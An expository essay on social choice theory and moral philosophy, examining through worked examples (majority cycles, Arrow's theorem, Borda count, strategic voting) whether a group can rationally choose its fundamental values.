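# Whether a Group Can Rationally Choose Its Fundamental Values

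## What it would mean for a group to choose its values

A group chooses its values when its members decide together what the group will treat as important for its own sake. Founders do this when they write the opening articles of a constitution, and members of a charity do it when they vote on its statement of purpose. The members of such groups usually disagree. Two fields bear on whether they can still reach a common position rationally, and not just by accident or force. Social choice theory studies how the views or interests of many individuals can yield one decision. Mathematicians in eighteenth-century France founded it, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Moral philosophy studies what is worth choosing, and its branch metaethics examines what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

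In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) asked whether there is any "rational basis" for saying that a society prefers one thing to another, given how much its members differ. The question is harder to answer when the choice is between values. A committee choosing between two bridges can compare how much traffic each would carry, but a committee choosing between liberty and equality has no such measure unless it has already decided what the two are for.

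### Fundamental values, preferences and rankings

A *fundamental value* is something a person holds to matter for its own sake. An *instrumental value* matters as a means to something else, as money does for most people. Someone might say that helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses this example to show that such explanations must end with something good in its own right. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of things good in themselves includes life, knowledge, friendship, adventure, freedom, security and the just distribution of goods.

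Two people can place the same value at different points in the chain. One citizen may want security for its own sake, while another wants it only because frightened people make little use of their liberty. If they disagree about how much security to have, part of the disagreement may be about means, and evidence could settle that part.

A person has a *preference* when they favour one option over another, for whatever reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes a preference, which belongs to someone, from the impersonal claim that one option is better than another. A *value judgement* is a belief in an impersonal claim that one option is better than, worse than or as good as another. A person's preferences and value judgements can conflict. For example, a landlord may prefer a city without rent control but sincerely judge that rent control would make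 the city better.

A *ranking* puts options in order, with ties allowed. Theorists usually want it to be *complete*, so that for any two options it either places one above the other or ties them. They also want it to be *transitive*: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Completeness can fail when a person has no common measure for two options. She may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and more thought may not help. Transitivity can fail too, at least for ties. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee stand in a row, each with one grain of sugar more or less than the next. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain ranks each cup level with its neighbour, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. For fundamental values, incompleteness is the more likely problem,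 because there is no deeper value to serve as a common measure.

### Three citizens and a majority cycle

Suppose three citizens, Ana, Ben and Carla, are writing a charter for their town. In it, they have to state whether liberty (L), equality (E) or security (S) takes precedence when these values conflict.

| Citizen | First | Second | Third | In short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Liberty | Equality | Security | LES |
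| Ben | Equality | Security | Liberty | ESL |
| Carla | Security | Liberty | Equality | SLE |

A *profile* lists every member's ranking. An *aggregation rule* assigns a ranking or choice for the group to every possible profile, including those that never arise. Three values can be ordered in six ways without ties, so three citizens can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. One rule always adopts Ana's ranking, and another always returns LES regardless of how the members rank the values. If the result must always be one of the six orders, there are 6<sup>216</sup> possible rules, a number with 169 digits, so a group that wants to choose sensibly needs conditions that rule some out.

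Majority voting on two values at a time is the obvious candidate, and it gives these results:

- Liberty beats equality by two to one, with Ana and Carla in favour.
- Equality beats security by two to one, with Ana and Ben in favour.
- Security beats liberty by two to one, with Ben and Carla in favour.

This is a *majority cycle*. Each citizen's own ranking is transitive, but the majority's is not, and each value loses to one of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts that the Marquis de Condorcet described the pattern in 1785. Counting first choices does not help, because each value has exactly one. Voting in rounds does not help either, because the order of the votes determines the result, so whoever draws up the agenda chooses the town's leading value. If the town votes first between liberty and equality, and then between the winner and security,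 security wins. If it starts with equality against security, liberty wins, and if it starts with security against liberty, equality wins.

Of the 216 profiles, 12 produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. If all profiles are equally likely, this share grows with the number of voters and options, so large electorates should run into cycles often. But people's rankings are not random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. The three citizens' cycle is therefore possible in a real town but not necessarily typical. Changing the voting rule would not necessarily solve the problem, since Arrow proved that every rule meeting a few mild-looking conditions faces a similar one.

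### Coherence and reasons

To choose its values "rationally", a group must rank them coherently and have good reasons for adopting that ranking. Philosophers call the first requirement structural rationality and the second substantive rationality.

A cyclic ranking of values fails the demand for coherence, and the simplest objection to it is that it gives no guidance. A town that ranks liberty over equality, equality over security, and security over liberty still doesn't know which to put first. Another objection is the "money pump", in which a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays ten cents for each swap and ends up with the stamp she began with. Similarly, if the town's charter put liberty first, a majority would pay a small fee to put security first, another to put equality first, and a third to restore liberty. This works only if the majority will always pay something for the next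 change, whatever it has already spent. A town that remembers what it has spent might well stop, but it would still have no guidance about which value to put first.

Coherence alone, however, is easy to achieve. The citizens could draw lots and adopt LES, which is complete and transitive and overrules only the majority for security over liberty. ESL and SLE would each overrule only one majority too, and nothing in the profile favours any of the three. A coherent ranking can also be vile, for example if the town put the humiliation of a minority first and arranged everything else to suit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* explains that several philosophers separate coherence from reasons to avoid "bootstrapping", in which merely holding an immoral attitude gives a person a reason to adopt more like it.

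Some philosophers doubt that coherence is a separate demand of rationality. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the philosopher Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* describes a recent trend towards the view that rationality is responding correctly to reasons, with coherence as a by-product. Worsnip defends the opposite view, that structural rationality, which demands coherence, is real and cannot be reduced to responding to reasons. For the three citizens, the dispute mainly affects the explanation of what has gone wrong. If "better than" is transitive, at least one of the three majority comparisons must be mistaken when read as a value judgement, so a town that responded perfectly to reasons would never endorse all three. On Worsnip's view, endorsing all three is itself irrational, whichever of them is mistaken.

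All this assumes that a town can be rational or irrational. Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, treats the individual participant as the only real decision-maker, so rationality applies to each person's pursuit of her own goals. On this view, the cycle is an awkward result, but nobody has been irrational.

The philosopher Christian List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* helps show when the objection holds. An *aggregate* attitude summarises individual attitudes under some rule, as an opinion poll does, and a poll is not faulty because its results are incoherent. A *common* attitude is one that every member holds, with all of them aware that the others hold it too. Ana, Ben and Carla have no common ranking of any two values. A *corporate* attitude belongs to a group organised enough to act on its own beliefs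 and goals, such as a court or a company. Corporate attitudes must be at least minimally coherent, or there would be no ground for treating the group as an agent. So Buchanan and Tullock's doubt has force against anyone who calls a mere tally of the townspeople's opinions irrational, but much less force once the town has a council that must act on the charter. List also argues that a group agent may have to depart from the majority view on particular questions to stay coherent, as the town would by adopting LES.

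### Interests, ballots and moral facts

The three rankings in the table could be evidence of different things. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2016) separates three tasks that share the same mathematics. In each task, theorists usually impose a *Pareto condition*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In its weak form, the group ranks one option above another if everyone does. In its strong form, the group does so if at least one person does and nobody ranks the two the other way.

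*Interest aggregation* starts from how well off each person would be. Here, "LES" means that Ana's life would go best under a charter that puts liberty first, and the aim is to find the best charter, judged by its effects on everyone's well-being. Ana's actual preferences may be a poor guide to her interests, so Adler would count the preferences she would have if she were rational, well informed and self-interested.

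A *voting rule* starts from ballots and is meant to produce a decision that the group's institutions can carry out. The Pareto condition remains plausible whether people vote out of self-interest, principle or spite.

*Metaethical aggregation* arises from a theory on which moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisors would prefer. Only impartial moral preferences count, which excludes the purely self-interested preferences that interest aggregation calls for. The aim is to say what the moral facts are when the advisors disagree.

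The meaning of the cycle depends on what the rankings represent. If they are ballots, the town needs a fair way to break the deadlock, and a lottery might do. If they are reports of interests, they leave out how much each charter matters to each person. A charter of liberty might transform Ana's life while Ben and Carla would hardly notice the difference. A ranking of the three values cannot record that, and Sen has long argued that judgements of social welfare may need such information. If the rankings are the moral preferences of ideal advisors, a lottery is useless, because drawing a slip of paper cannot make equality matter more than security. A real town that votes on its charter is running a ballot, though many of its voters may hope to find out what is right. The two-to-one vote for equality over security settles what the town will do, but not whether equality matters more.

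### What is best for the group as a whole

Instead of liberty, equality or security, a group might put *collective optimality* at the top of its charter, meaning what is best for the group as a whole. The phrase has three senses, which an example can distinguish. Ana and Ben farm neighbouring plots and share a broken irrigation ditch. Each can help to repair it or stay at home. The county might also repair the ditch along a line that suits Ben, but nothing the two farmers do can bring this about. The numbers stand for well-being.

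| What happens | Ana | Ben | Total | Pareto-optimal? | Welfare maximum? | Best joint pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repair | 6 | 6 | 12 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only Ana repairs | 1 | 10 | 11 | Yes | No | No |
| Only Ben repairs | 10 | 1 | 11 | Yes | No | No |
| Neither repairs | 2 | 2 | 4 | No | No | No |
| The county repairs | 4 | 9 | 13 | Yes | Yes | No |

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no one could be better off without someone else being worse off. Four of the five outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including the one in which Ana does all the work and ends with 1, because any improvement for her would make Ben worse off. The standard is easy to meet and, as Sen points out, does not take into account how well-being is distributed.

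The *welfare maximum* is the outcome with the greatest total, here the county's repair. Finding it requires weighing Ben's gains against Ana's losses. From the 1930s many economists followed Lionel Robbins in thinking that such comparisons between people had no scientific basis, and they used Pareto's test instead. Those who allow comparisons may also give some people's well-being more weight. If the well-being of the worse-off farmer counts double, joint repair scores 18 and the county's repair 17, so the welfare maximum becomes joint repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes a range of such formulas, from the plain sum to the *maximin* criterion, which gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off.

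The *best joint pattern* is the combination of everyone's actions that has the best result among those open to the group. Ana and Ben have four combinations open to them, and if total well-being is the measure of a good result, the best is for both to repair. Unlike the welfare maximum, this is a pattern of conduct in which each person has a part. A person may be worse off for playing their part. Ana is better off staying at home whatever Ben does, since she gets 10 instead of 6 if he repairs and 2 instead of 1 if he does not.

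Whichever sense is meant, people make three claims about collective optimality that need separate support. The weakest is that people value it. This psychological claim needs some care, because a person who works for the good of the group may do so only because they expect a share of the benefit.

A bolder claim is that people are right to value well-being for its own sake. Evidence about what people value cannot establish this, and neither can the fact that something is good *for* somebody. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one may still deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. One may similarly doubt that it is a good thing when a gang of thieves reaches its maximum total well-being.

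The boldest claim is that collective optimality prevails whenever it conflicts with liberty, equality or any other value. But something can be good for its own sake without outranking every other good. Plato's Socrates maintains in the *Protagoras* that pleasure is good as such, and in the *Philebus* he argues that it is not the highest good. A citizen could likewise hold that maximum welfare is worth pursuing for its own sake but does not justify every loss of liberty it might require.

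## Arrow's theorem applied to rankings of values

For more than a century and a half after Condorcet described the majority cycle, theorists examined voting rules one at a time. Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule should have and proved that no rule has them all. He had in mind rankings of policies or states of society, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice notes that the theorem also applies to conflicting rankings of values. How much the theorem should worry a group choosing its values depends on whether Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for values as for tastes.

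### What the theorem rules out

Suppose a finite group of two or more people wants a rule for ranking at least three options. Arrow's conditions, in the form now standard and set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), are these:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings, including rankings with ties.
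- *Ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every member ranks one option strictly above another, so does the group.
- *Independence* (in full, "independence of irrelevant alternatives"): the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. If each member ranks liberty and equality the same way in two profiles, the group must rank them the same way in both.
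- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member whose strict rankings the group always follows, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the ordering condition, a rule that always returns LES fails only weak Pareto, and a rule that always adopts Ana's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. With just two options, however, majority voting meets all five.

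### How the conditions produce a dictator

In the proof, a coalition is *decisive* for liberty over equality if the group ranks liberty above equality whenever all the coalition's members do, however everyone else ranks them. It is decisive overall if this holds for every pair of options. Weak Pareto makes the whole group decisive. The version of the proof that Starr and Moon (2010) taught then has two steps. First, a coalition that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Second, any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition.

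To see how power spreads, suppose a coalition gets liberty ranked above equality at least when everyone outside it holds the opposite view. According to *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023), Sen introduced this weaker kind of power and called it being "almost decisive". Now suppose the coalition's members rank liberty first, equality second and security third (LES), while everyone else puts equality above both liberty and security and ranks those two however they like.

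1. The group ranks liberty above equality, because the coalition prevails on that pair.
2. The group ranks equality above security, because everyone does.
3. By transitivity, the group ranks liberty above security.

The outsiders could have held any views about liberty and security. By independence, only people's views on that pair can affect the group's ranking of it. So the coalition is fully decisive for liberty over security.

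A similar profile gives the coalition power to rank security above equality. Suppose its members rank security first, liberty second and equality third, while everyone else puts both security and equality above liberty. The group ranks security above liberty, because everyone does, and liberty above equality, because the coalition prevails. It therefore ranks security above equality, however the outsiders rank those two. Repeating both steps with the new pairs gives the coalition power over all six comparisons, counting liberty over equality and equality over liberty separately.

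The town's own profile shows why decisive coalitions shrink. Suppose Ana (LES) and Ben (ESL) are together decisive, while Carla (SLE) is outside their coalition. Ana and Ben both rank equality above security, so the town does too. The town must also rank liberty against security:

- If it puts liberty above security, Ana has prevailed alone, since Ben and Carla both favour security.
- If it does not, security is at least level with liberty. Equality is above security, so it is also above liberty. Ben has then prevailed alone, since Ana and Carla both favour liberty over equality.

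By independence, whoever prevailed would do so in every profile where people divide the same way on that pair. Anyone decisive about one pair is decisive about every pair, so either Ana or Ben is decisive about everything. In a larger group, the same argument works with two parts of a coalition in place of Ana and Ben. Starting with everyone, one can repeatedly split the group and keep the decisive part. In a finite group this ends with one person, who is a dictator, but in an infinite group it need not end.

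Under majority voting, any two of the three citizens are decisive and no single citizen is. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a different proof that shows why majority voting cannot meet Arrow's conditions. If weak Pareto, independence and ordering hold, the members shared by any two decisive coalitions must also form a decisive coalition. Ben belongs to one majority with Ana and another with Carla, so he would have to be decisive alone. The same reasoning would make Ana and Carla each decisive alone, which is impossible when the three disagree.

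### Whether the conditions suit values

Arrow defended unrestricted domain on the ground that people often need a rule before anyone knows what the members prefer, so the rule must work for any preferences. This argument is weaker when something about those preferences is known in advance. If selfish people are dividing a pie, the rule need not provide for someone who wants the smallest slice. A town might likewise refuse to consider a ranking that puts the humiliation of a minority first. The theorem would still apply, because its proof needs only three options that people may rank in any order, and each of the six orders of liberty, equality and security could have sensible defenders. To avoid the theorem, the exclusions would have to impose a pattern on the remaining rankings, such as single-peakedness, in which the options lie along a shared line and each person likes them less the further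 they are from her favourite.

The philosopher Susan Hurley considered a different use of the theorem, in which values take the place of voters. Suppose the mayor ranks three budgets by how well they serve liberty, then by equality, and then by security. Hurley argued that unrestricted domain should not be required in such a case, because a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way. Her argument may allow one person weighing several values to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but it does not help Ana, Ben and Carla, because any of them could come to rank the three values in any order.

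Weak Pareto is very hard to reject when people are reporting their tastes. Arrow thought it debatable only for someone who favoured "systematically denying people whatever they want". That defence has less force for value judgements, since unanimous support doesn't improve a charter that expresses a false judgement. A unanimous ranking may also rest on contradictory beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Ana might rank security above liberty because she expects an attack on the town, and Ben because he expects none and thinks security will not reduce liberty. A ranking of what matters for its own sake should not depend on such forecasts, so this difficulty mainly affects lists that mix fundamental values with means to them.

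Independence is the most disputed condition. Arrow once argued that the choice among surviving candidates should not depend on how voters ranked a candidate who has died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody's ranking changes when a candidate dies, whereas independence compares profiles in which rankings do change. The political theorist Gerry Mackie found an ambiguity in the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

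Independence is easier to defend for values than for tastes, because whether liberty matters more than equality seems to depend only on liberty and equality. If Carla changes her mind only about security, it would be strange for the charter to reverse its order of liberty and equality. But where she ranks security may be evidence of how far apart she places the other two. Independence is therefore plausible as a claim about what makes one value more important than another, but less plausible as a limit on the evidence a group may use.

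Arrow's definition of a dictator does not require the person to have any influence, so non-dictatorship is less plainly a demand of fairness than it looks. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who always adopts the opinion of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator although he only follows others. Someone who thinks values are true or false might even welcome a dictator with excellent judgement. But with an unrestricted domain, the group's ranking would match hers even if she came to put the humiliation of a minority first and everyone else objected.

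The remaining condition is ordering, which requires the group's ranking to be complete and transitive. Completeness is the hardest of Arrow's conditions to defend when the options are values. If one person can reasonably be unable to say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda, a group can reasonably leave two fundamental values unranked. Transitivity is harder to give up, at least if "better than" is itself transitive. Arrow later defended it on the practical ground that it keeps the result from depending on the order in which the group considers its options. The economist Charles Plott showed that transitive strict rankings are enough for this, even if ties are not transitive.

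### Whether it matters what the options are

In the blog post *Social Choice Theory: A Case of Moral Blindness*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects to the whole approach because it ranks options without regard to what they are. He imagines a group with three options: murder everyone outside the group, murder only the outsiders over six feet tall, or murder no one. Every member's first choice is to murder all the outsiders. Caplan concludes that the group should still murder no one, and that any rule with a different result is wrong. He explicitly argues against a condition from an older version of the theorem, which requires every group ranking to be the result of some profile. The example is an equally strong objection to weak Pareto, which would require the group to rank murdering all the outsiders above murdering no one.

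One reply is that the theorem is about procedures, not whether the choices they produce are right. Arrow showed that no procedure has all five properties, but it does not follow that whatever a unanimous group chooses is right. A person who rejects weak Pareto because of the murder case has a reason not to want one of the properties, but has not found an error in the proof. Caplan anticipates this reply and asks what the point of the theory is if it gives no moral guidance. But people who disagree about morality still need some way to decide, and it helps them to know which combinations of properties no procedure can have.

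Caplan also reports a reply from his colleague Alex Tabarrok, who suggests that the theory is about choosing among morally acceptable options, so the group should strike out both massacres and then vote on what remains. Caplan accepts this but thinks it reduces social choice theorists from moral architects to "moral interior decorators". Tabarrok's proposal is also difficult to apply when a group is choosing its fundamental values, because the town needs a standard of acceptability to strike out the unacceptable ones, and its charter was meant to supply that standard. If the town already has a standard, Arrow's theorem still applies to the acceptable values when three or more remain.

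Caplan's charge of blindness is only partly fair, because Arrow's conditions do not directly require a rule to treat all options alike. A town could require unanimity to rank security above liberty, and a simple majority for every other comparison, without violating independence. A separate condition, called *neutrality*, requires a rule to ignore what the options are. But special protection for liberty is incompatible with Arrow's other conditions, because his proof shows that a coalition that is decisive on one pair of options is decisive on every pair, including the one the town wanted to protect.

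### Using more information than rankings

The theorem assumes that the rule receives only rankings. Suppose instead that each citizen scores the importance of every value. Ana gives liberty 9, equality 2 and security 1. Ben gives equality 5, security 4 and liberty 3, and Carla gives security 6, liberty 4 and equality 3. Liberty has the highest total with 16 points, followed by security with 11 and equality with 10.

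If we multiply Ben's scores by ten, the proportions between them stay the same, but equality now leads with 55 points, followed by security with 47 and liberty with 43. Unless something fixes the size of Ben's unit relative to Ana's, his original and multiplied scores carry the same information, so there is no reason for a rule to treat them differently. Sen proved that scores avoid the impossibility only if they allow some comparison between people. Several kinds of comparison are enough. For well-being, these include comparing how well off two people are, how much each would gain from a change, or whether each is above or below a common zero point.

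Value judgements are harder to compare between people. A common scale might measure how strongly people hold their convictions, but a fanatic can hold a conviction more strongly than a thoughtful person without having better grounds for it. The scale could instead measure how important each value really is, but the citizens disagree about that.

Grading the values is a less demanding way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The citizens could grade each value as essential, important, useful or trivial, and the town could then rank the values by their median grades.

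| Value | Ana | Ben | Carla | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Essential | Trivial | Important | Important |
| Equality | Useful | Essential | Useful | Useful |
| Security | Trivial | Useful | Essential | Useful |

These grades fit the three original rankings, yet liberty comes first and the other two tie. For an odd number of people, ranking by the middle grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had not allowed for ballots of this kind. The method depends on people meaning the same thing by "essential". The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for the grades may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result holds.

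### The Borda count and Maskin's defence of it

A group can also keep to rankings and give up independence. The best-known rule that does this is the Borda count. With three options, each voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second gets 2 and the third gets 1. In the town's cycle, every value gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points. This three-way tie is coherent, but the town still has no single value in first place.

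Eric Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) argues that independence is stricter than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, which is its best justification. Suppose 40 of 100 voters rank liberty first, equality second and security third (LES), 25 rank them SEL and 35 rank them ELS. If only first choices count, liberty wins with 40 votes, although 60 voters prefer equality to liberty. Security is a spoiler because it takes 25 first choices that would otherwise have gone to equality. Independence prevents this, but it also prevents the group from using evidence about how strongly people feel.

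The number of options a voter ranks between two others is evidence of how strongly she prefers one of the two to the other. Suppose an observer knows that a voter assigns the values 10, 6 and 1 to liberty, equality and security, but doesn't know which option has which value. If she ranks security between liberty and equality, the values of liberty and equality must be 10 and 1, a gap of 9. If she ranks security last, they are 10 and 6, a gap of 4. If she ranks it first, they are 6 and 1, a gap of 5. Maskin shows that the expected gap between two options is always larger when the third ranks between them, provided that the observer has no prior reason to treat the options differently.

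He therefore proposes a weaker condition. The group must rank two options the same way in two profiles if each member ranks them the same way in both profiles, with the same number of other options between them. This still rules out the spoiler, because security did not lie between liberty and equality on any of the 25 ballots, and moving it to the bottom would not put it there. The first two rows of this table, which restate Maskin's example in terms of values, show that the Borda count meets the weaker condition but violates Arrow's.

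| Ballots | Liberty | Equality | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 LSE, 55 ELS | 245 | 210 | 145 | – |
| 45 LES, 55 ELS | 245 | 255 | 100 | – |
| 45 LPES, 55 ELPS | 345 | 310 | 100 | 245 |

Between the first row and the second, 45 voters move security from second place to last. No voter changes how they rank liberty against equality, yet equality overtakes liberty in the group's ranking. Maskin would explain that the 45 voters have revealed a smaller gap between liberty and equality.

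Maskin also proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the weaker condition and several others. The rule must accept every profile, treat all voters alike and treat all options alike. Added support for an option must help it, and tiny changes in the electorate must not cause jumps in the result. If separate parts of the electorate all arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top must also win in the whole electorate. The proof assumes infinitely many voters, none of whom ranks options as tied. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) extends the result to finite electorates with more than three options. For exactly three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy the weaker condition and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count.

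Two of Maskin's assumptions fit values less well than they fit candidates. One is that the observer has no reason to treat the options differently. Maskin defends it for a rule that people adopt before they know what it will be used for, but people drafting a charter know that they are comparing liberty with equality. They also decide how finely to divide the values. In the last row of the table, privacy (P) has been separated from liberty, and every voter ranks it directly below liberty. First place is now worth four points, and liberty overtakes equality although no one has changed their mind about either. Liberty's lead over equality on the 45 ballots has grown only because privacy now sits between them.

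The other doubtful assumption is that the rule treats all options alike, and Caplan's complaint applies here too. Maskin himself says this requirement need not apply to amendment procedures, which may favour the status quo. The Borda count also makes a comparison between people that no voter has endorsed. One citizen who ranks liberty two places above equality cancels two who rank equality one place above liberty.

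### Accepting less coherence

A group might instead give up completeness, which is one part of the ordering condition. It could then rank one value above another only when every member does, and leave all other pairs unranked. This rule is transitive and satisfies every other condition. But Ana, Ben and Carla do not all agree on any pair, so their charter would contain no rankings. In general, the charter would not resolve the conflicts that members need it to settle.

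The town could instead keep completeness and require transitivity only for strict rankings. Ties then need not be transitive, as with the cups of coffee. Suppose Ana ranks the values LES, Ben and Carla both rank them SLE, and the town calls two values level unless everyone agrees on their order. Liberty is then above equality, but security is level with both. This position would make sense in a charter, and it might honestly reflect the town's views.

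The drawback is that every citizen has a veto. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions, and whose strict rankings are always transitive, has a set of *oligarchs*. When all the oligarchs rank one option above another, so does the group, and the group never ranks one option strictly above another if any oligarch ranks them the opposite way. The oligarchs may be the whole town, a few families or one person.

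The proof of Arrow's theorem helps explain why. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, notes that the step that spreads a coalition's power needs only strict rankings to be transitive, while the step that shrinks the coalition needs full transitivity. Without full transitivity, the town can put equality above security, and security level with liberty, without having to put equality above liberty. Decisive coalitions can therefore stop shrinking before they reach one person.

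Each member of the smallest decisive coalition then has a veto. Suppose Ana belongs to it and ranks liberty above security, but the group ranks security above liberty. Now suppose everyone keeps their views on that pair, but Ana ranks equality between the two, the coalition's other members rank it first, and all outsiders rank it below liberty. The whole coalition ranks equality above security, so the group does too. The group still ranks security above liberty, so it must also rank equality above liberty. Only the coalition's other members rank equality above liberty, so they would be decisive without Ana, which contradicts the assumption that the coalition was the smallest.

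Sen concluded that arbitrary power persists in some form as long as the group's choices must show some regularity, such as the absence of cycles. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, respond by requiring a different kind of regularity. They let a group choose a set of acceptable options and ask only that the whole set stay the same when rejected options are removed. The town could then declare all three values acceptable when all three conflict, and follow the majority when only two do. It would accept equality in a three-way conflict but reject it in favour of liberty when only those two conflicted. Ordinary standards of rational choice forbid this, and the three-way conflict would also remain unsettled.

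### Gaining by misreporting one's values

So far the citizens have reported their rankings honestly. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that under almost any voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by lying. Their theorem concerns rules that always pick exactly one winner and need not rank the other options. Suppose such a rule accepts every profile and allows at least three options to win. Unless it has a dictator, a voter in some profile can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) derives it by showing once again that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.

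Suppose the town adds prosperity to its list and uses the Borda count, with four points for first place. Ana's sincere ranking is liberty, equality, security, prosperity. Ben and Carla now both rank equality first, then liberty, security and prosperity.

| Ana's ballot | Liberty | Equality | Security | Prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere: equality second | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| False: equality last | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

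Ana gets the result she wants by ranking equality below security and prosperity, though she thinks it matters more than either. When critics pointed out that voters could manipulate his scheme in this way, Borda is said to have replied that it was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, two medieval advocates of voting methods, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

When people are voting on their interests, a tactical ballot like Ana's may be no worse than hard bargaining. In a vote on values, it makes the charter reflect her tactics instead of her beliefs. It also undermines Maskin's argument for the Borda count, because Ana has put two other values between liberty and equality, and he treats such a gap as a sign of strong feeling.

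Voters who could gain by lying about their rankings may not do so, because they would need to know how others will vote and work out which false ranking would help. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some rules this calculation can be too hard to carry out in practice. That difficulty offers little protection in a small town where the citizens have argued for months and know one another's rankings. If only two values are on the ballot, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, but whoever chooses the two has much of the power over the charter.

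## Why value judgements are not combined as preferences are

Arrow's theorem applies to any set of rankings, whether they record what people want or what they believe is better. But a rule that treats people's preferences fairly may be a poor way to combine their beliefs, because beliefs can be false and people usually hold them for reasons. A group that combines its members' value judgements may therefore adopt a ranking that is false or that their reasons do not support.

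### Tastes and values

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), an early statement of his theorem, Arrow distinguished two ways a person might rank states of society. He might rank them by his *tastes*, considering only what he himself would consume, or by his *values*, which also include his general standards of equity. Arrow admitted that the border is unclear, since a person may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as his own. Markets respond only to tastes. Arrow thought the search for a social maximum should start from values, because they cover everything a person wants, including how other people should live.

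Combining people's wants raises the question of which wants should count. Arrow compared a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land with his "extreme distaste for the existence of heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would count the dislike of smoke and ignore the distaste for heathenism, but some would do the reverse, and the two attitudes do not differ in form. Deciding which attitudes count is itself a value judgement, so Arrow concluded that a general theory must include "values about values".

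Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000) develop this idea in *Consistency between tastes and values* by distinguishing two kinds of values. A person's *end-values* limit which rankings of social states she finds acceptable. For example, she may accept only rankings that place a more equal distribution of income above a less equal one. Her *aggregation-values*, such as the Pareto condition, concern how the social ranking should depend on people's tastes.

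The two kinds of value can conflict once tastes are taken into account. Suppose a member of parliament campaigns for strict immigration laws but employs an illegal immigrant as a babysitter, because she costs less and doesn't complain when he comes home late. Gravel and colleagues test his consistency by imagining that everyone shares his tastes and combining them by a method he accepts. If he accepts that society should do whatever serves everyone's interests, the result is a liberal immigration policy, which conflicts with his end-values. The test reveals this inconsistency but doesn't determine whether he should dismiss the babysitter or drop the campaign.

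Ana could be in a similar position. She may believe both that liberty should come first in the charter and that the majority should decide. If the majority puts security first, she has to choose between an end-value (liberty) and an aggregation-value (majority rule), and the result of the vote does not settle which she should choose.

### When most people see no difference

Arrow's "values" are a person's broad wants, whereas a value judgement is a belief. The philosopher Rabinowicz argues in *Democracy* (2011) that this difference affects which aggregation rules are acceptable, even when the rankings are identical. He restated the argument in *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences* (2016).

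Suppose 100 townspeople compare liberty with equality. Ten rank liberty higher, and the other ninety rank the two equally. The strong Pareto condition requires the town to rank liberty higher, because some people do and nobody ranks equality higher. This is sensible if the rankings express preferences, since putting liberty first pleases ten people and disappoints no one.

If the rankings express value judgements rather than preferences, the ninety disagree with the ten, because they believe that liberty and equality matter equally. A town that put liberty first would adopt the opinion of a tenth of its citizens over the opposing opinion of everyone else. Rabinowicz concludes that any reasonable method of combining value rankings will sometimes violate strong Pareto.

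He makes the same point about a related condition, Indifference, which requires the result to stay the same if the group leaves out everyone who ranks all the options equally. Leaving these people out does no harm when the rankings report preferences, since no result could frustrate them, but when the rankings report judgements, it excludes one side of a disagreement.

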